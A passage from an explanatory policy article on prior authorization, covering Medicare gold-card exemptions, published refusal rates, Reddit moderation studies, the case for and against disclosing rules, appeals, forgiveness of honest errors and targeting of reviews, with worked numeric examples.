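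Contractors have financial reasons both to grant exemptions and to withhold them. CMS pays them nothing for refusing a request from an exempt doctor. For other refusals, CMS's participant guide sets their share at 25% of the treatment's average cost before deductions, higher than the 20% that EFF reported. Suppose a doctor would make 100 requests for $1,000 treatments, and the contractor would refuse 10 of them without challenge. Exempting the doctor would save the contractor 100 reviews but lose it up to $2,500 in payments. If it lost the full $2,500, it would gain money overall only if each review cost more than $25.

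### What exempt doctors might do

Doctors who are exempt from review may start ordering more. Gupta warns that they could become "more indiscriminate", which would mean the sentinel effect disappears along with the review. In AcademyHealth's example of what can happen without review, traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted the products, spent about 93% less on similar patients. But exempt doctors have good records to begin with, and habits can outlast a rule, as may have happened with the Israeli doctors who kept prescribing less cefuroxime.

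AcademyHealth found no study of how gold cards affect spending or patients' health, so the case for them and the fear that doctors will abuse them both rest on reasoning.

WISeR contractors can check up to 10 of an exempt doctor's records a year, and Medicare takes back the payment for any treatment that fails the check. Ten records are too few to judge a doctor reliably. Virtix says doctors may lose their exemption if their results are not above 80%, so two failures out of ten are enough. A doctor with 10% unjustified claims has a 26% chance of failing, while one with 30% has a 15% chance of passing. If Virtix applies the same wording when the threshold rises to 90%, a single failure will be enough, and a doctor with 5% unjustified claims will have a 40% chance of failing.

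Doctors in Washington can also decline a gold card. That could make sense for a doctor who would rather do the paperwork and know in advance that Medicare will pay than risk having to return the money.

### Clear rules and reasons

People may withdraw because they overestimate the chance of a false refusal. Published refusal rates could correct this mistake or make it worse. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that major American insurers refused between 2% and 25% of requests last year. These rates include refusals of ineligible requests, so an eligible patient's risk of refusal should be lower.

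Medicare Advantage figures allow a rough estimate of an eligible request's chance of refusal. The plans refused 7.7% of requests in 2024. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 13% of a random sample of refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Together these figures imply that about 1% of all requests were wrongly refused. If every approved request was eligible, an eligible request also had about a 1% chance of refusal. The two figures come from different years, and the risk is probably much higher for some services, such as inpatient rehabilitation, where plans refused 54% of requests. An insurer could publish its rate of wrongful refusals for each service, but it would have to pay clinicians to recheck a random sample.

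An experiment on Reddit suggests that stating the rules can encourage people to take part. J. Nathan Matias, who also worked on the study of Twitter takedowns, randomly chose which of 2,190 science discussions would have the rules posted at the top. He reports in *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (2019) that newcomers' compliance rose by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by 70% on average. The notice cost almost nothing and reached people before they had written anything.

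Explaining a refusal may help too, though the evidence is weaker. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert's 2019 paper *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that when moderators explained a removal, the user was less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, so explaining need not take much of a moderator's time. But moderators chose when to explain, and may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn.

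Someone who never posts never gets such an explanation, but may see one addressed to somebody else. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) compared Reddit users who had seen explanations of why other people's posts were removed with similar users who had not. Those who had seen them went on to post more. This study wasn't a randomised experiment either, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

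### When disclosure helps cheats more

Cheats can also use clear rules to learn what to fake. Whether publishing a rule is worthwhile depends on how many honest people it helps and how many cheats it lets through. Suppose 30 honest people are refused because they left out a document, and publishing the requirement leads 25 of them to send it. If letting one cheat through is four times as bad as refusing one honest person, publishing does more good than harm as long as it lets through no more than 6 extra cheats.

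Disclosing a rule favours honest people when they can easily prove what it asks for and cheats can't easily fake it. If the required document is a scan that the gatekeeper can verify with the hospital, perhaps 2 cheats will manage to forge one, whereas 20 might tick a box saying that the patient has tried another drug. Disclosure also does less harm if cheats already know the rule, for example because they have sent in many requests to see which succeed.

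An operator can publish its rules without revealing how it enforces them. A tax authority, for example, can list the deductions it allows but keep secret how it chooses returns to audit. An honest taxpayer then knows what to claim, and a cheat can't be sure which false claims will go unnoticed. These arguments come from reasoning and from models of strategic classification. The Reddit studies don't test them, because someone who follows a forum's rules has usually done what the forum wanted, whereas someone who sends a gatekeeper the right document may have forged it.

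### Appeals

An appeal can reverse a false refusal, but only for someone who applies and then contests the refusal. Few patients or doctors in Medicare Advantage appeal. AcademyHealth points out that appealing takes time, paperwork and knowledge that an appeal is possible, and that people who appeal tend to have stronger cases. Help at home may also matter. In a survey of American cancer patients, three quarters had recently faced prior authorization, and in half of those cases the patient or family had to get involved.

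The prospect of an appeal can still encourage someone to apply. For a patient with *B* = 100, *L* = 50 and *C* = 20 who expects a 60% chance of refusal, applying without the possibility of an appeal is worth −10. If an appeal takes 10 units of effort and has an 80% chance of succeeding and wiping out the loss, applying is worth +56. But if she believes that only one appeal in ten succeeds, applying is worth −7, and she stays away. A generous appeals process may therefore not encourage people who don't know how often appeals succeed.

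Publicising success rates would be cheap, but reviewers would have more appeals to handle, including some from people who were rightly refused. The evidence on who appeals comes from insurers' records and surveys, but the claim that making appeals better known would bring back people who had withdrawn is based on the formula.

### Forgiving honest mistakes

Forgiving errors reduces what an applicant loses after a refusal. The simplest way is to waive the penalty for everyone's first error. For the honest person in the earlier example, who faced a loss of 300, this raises the value of applying from −20 to +55. But it also raises the value for the cheat from +40 to +160, because every cheat gets one attempt without a penalty.

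Forgiving only good-faith errors avoids this, if the gatekeeper can recognise them. Danish tax auditors tried to, and the people they judged to have made innocent mistakes paid much more tax in later years. But cheats have a reason to claim they made a mistake, so someone has to examine the evidence in each case. Another option is a penalty that starts near zero and grows with the size of the error, as in Calfee and Craswell's model, so that the gatekeeper doesn't have to judge intent.

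A dispute in Texas concerned the same term of the formula, over a bill that would have created new penalties for defrauding private insurers. *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (Pierce, 2025) reports that the Texas Medical Association helped defeat the bill, arguing that it could punish doctors for good-faith disagreements over billing. The association represents doctors, so it has an interest in weaker penalties, but the danger it described is real if courts can't easily tell a disagreement from a fraud.

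The closest experiment is Simonse's simulated household, but it didn't test whether a smaller demand for repayment, an apology or a promise of forgiveness would have stopped participants giving up the benefit. Norway's tax audits suggest that forgiveness need not make people careless, since taxpayers claimed less after a correction even though the authority penalised almost nobody.

### Fewer checks on honest people

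Better targeting of reviews could encourage more honest people to apply. Suppose a review takes an honest applicant 60 units of effort and carries a 25% risk of a false refusal, which would lose her another 100. If approval is worth 100 to her and a review is certain, applying is worth −10. If the gatekeeper reviews only one in five requests like hers and approves the rest at once, applying is worth +78, so she applies. Her request also helps keep down the share of requests that are fraudulent. In the earlier example of retraining, the gatekeeper began refusing incomplete files only because so many honest people had left.

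Targeting reviews lets some cheats through because they look honest. If a model does the targeting, the problem of changing data also returns, because the operator no longer learns the truth about requests it doesn't review, and cheats can copy whatever the model treats as low risk. Randomly reviewing a small number of low-risk requests would reveal this, but it would also bother a few honest people.

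Gold cards change the data even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a contractor receives 400 requests from doctors with excellent records and approves 95%, and 600 from other doctors and approves 70%. It approves 80% overall. Once it exempts the first group, its approval rate falls to 70%, although it treats every remaining request as before. A model trained on the new records would rate requests as riskier than one trained on the old records, and a regulator might conclude that the contractor had become harsher.

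An operator can require approval for particular services instead of scoring people. Medicare did this with non-emergency ambulance rides for patients who need them repeatedly, a service with well-documented misuse. AcademyHealth describes a study of 1.7 million patients that compared states where Medicare required approval with similar states where it didn't. Spending on the rides fell by 77% and total Medicare spending by 2.4% per patient, and the study found no worsening in the measures of access and health it tracked. The study wasn't randomised. Every honest patient who needed the rides still had to go through the approval process.

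Insurers often review far more than this. Applying one large insurer's rules to traditional Medicare would affect more than 40% of its patients each year. Reviewing fewer patients would spare many honest people, unless insurers moved the checks to after treatment. AcademyHealth cites early analyses of hospital billing in which insurers deny more claims after treatment as they reduce prior authorization. Doctors then need fewer approvals before treating a patient, but may not be paid for work they have already done.
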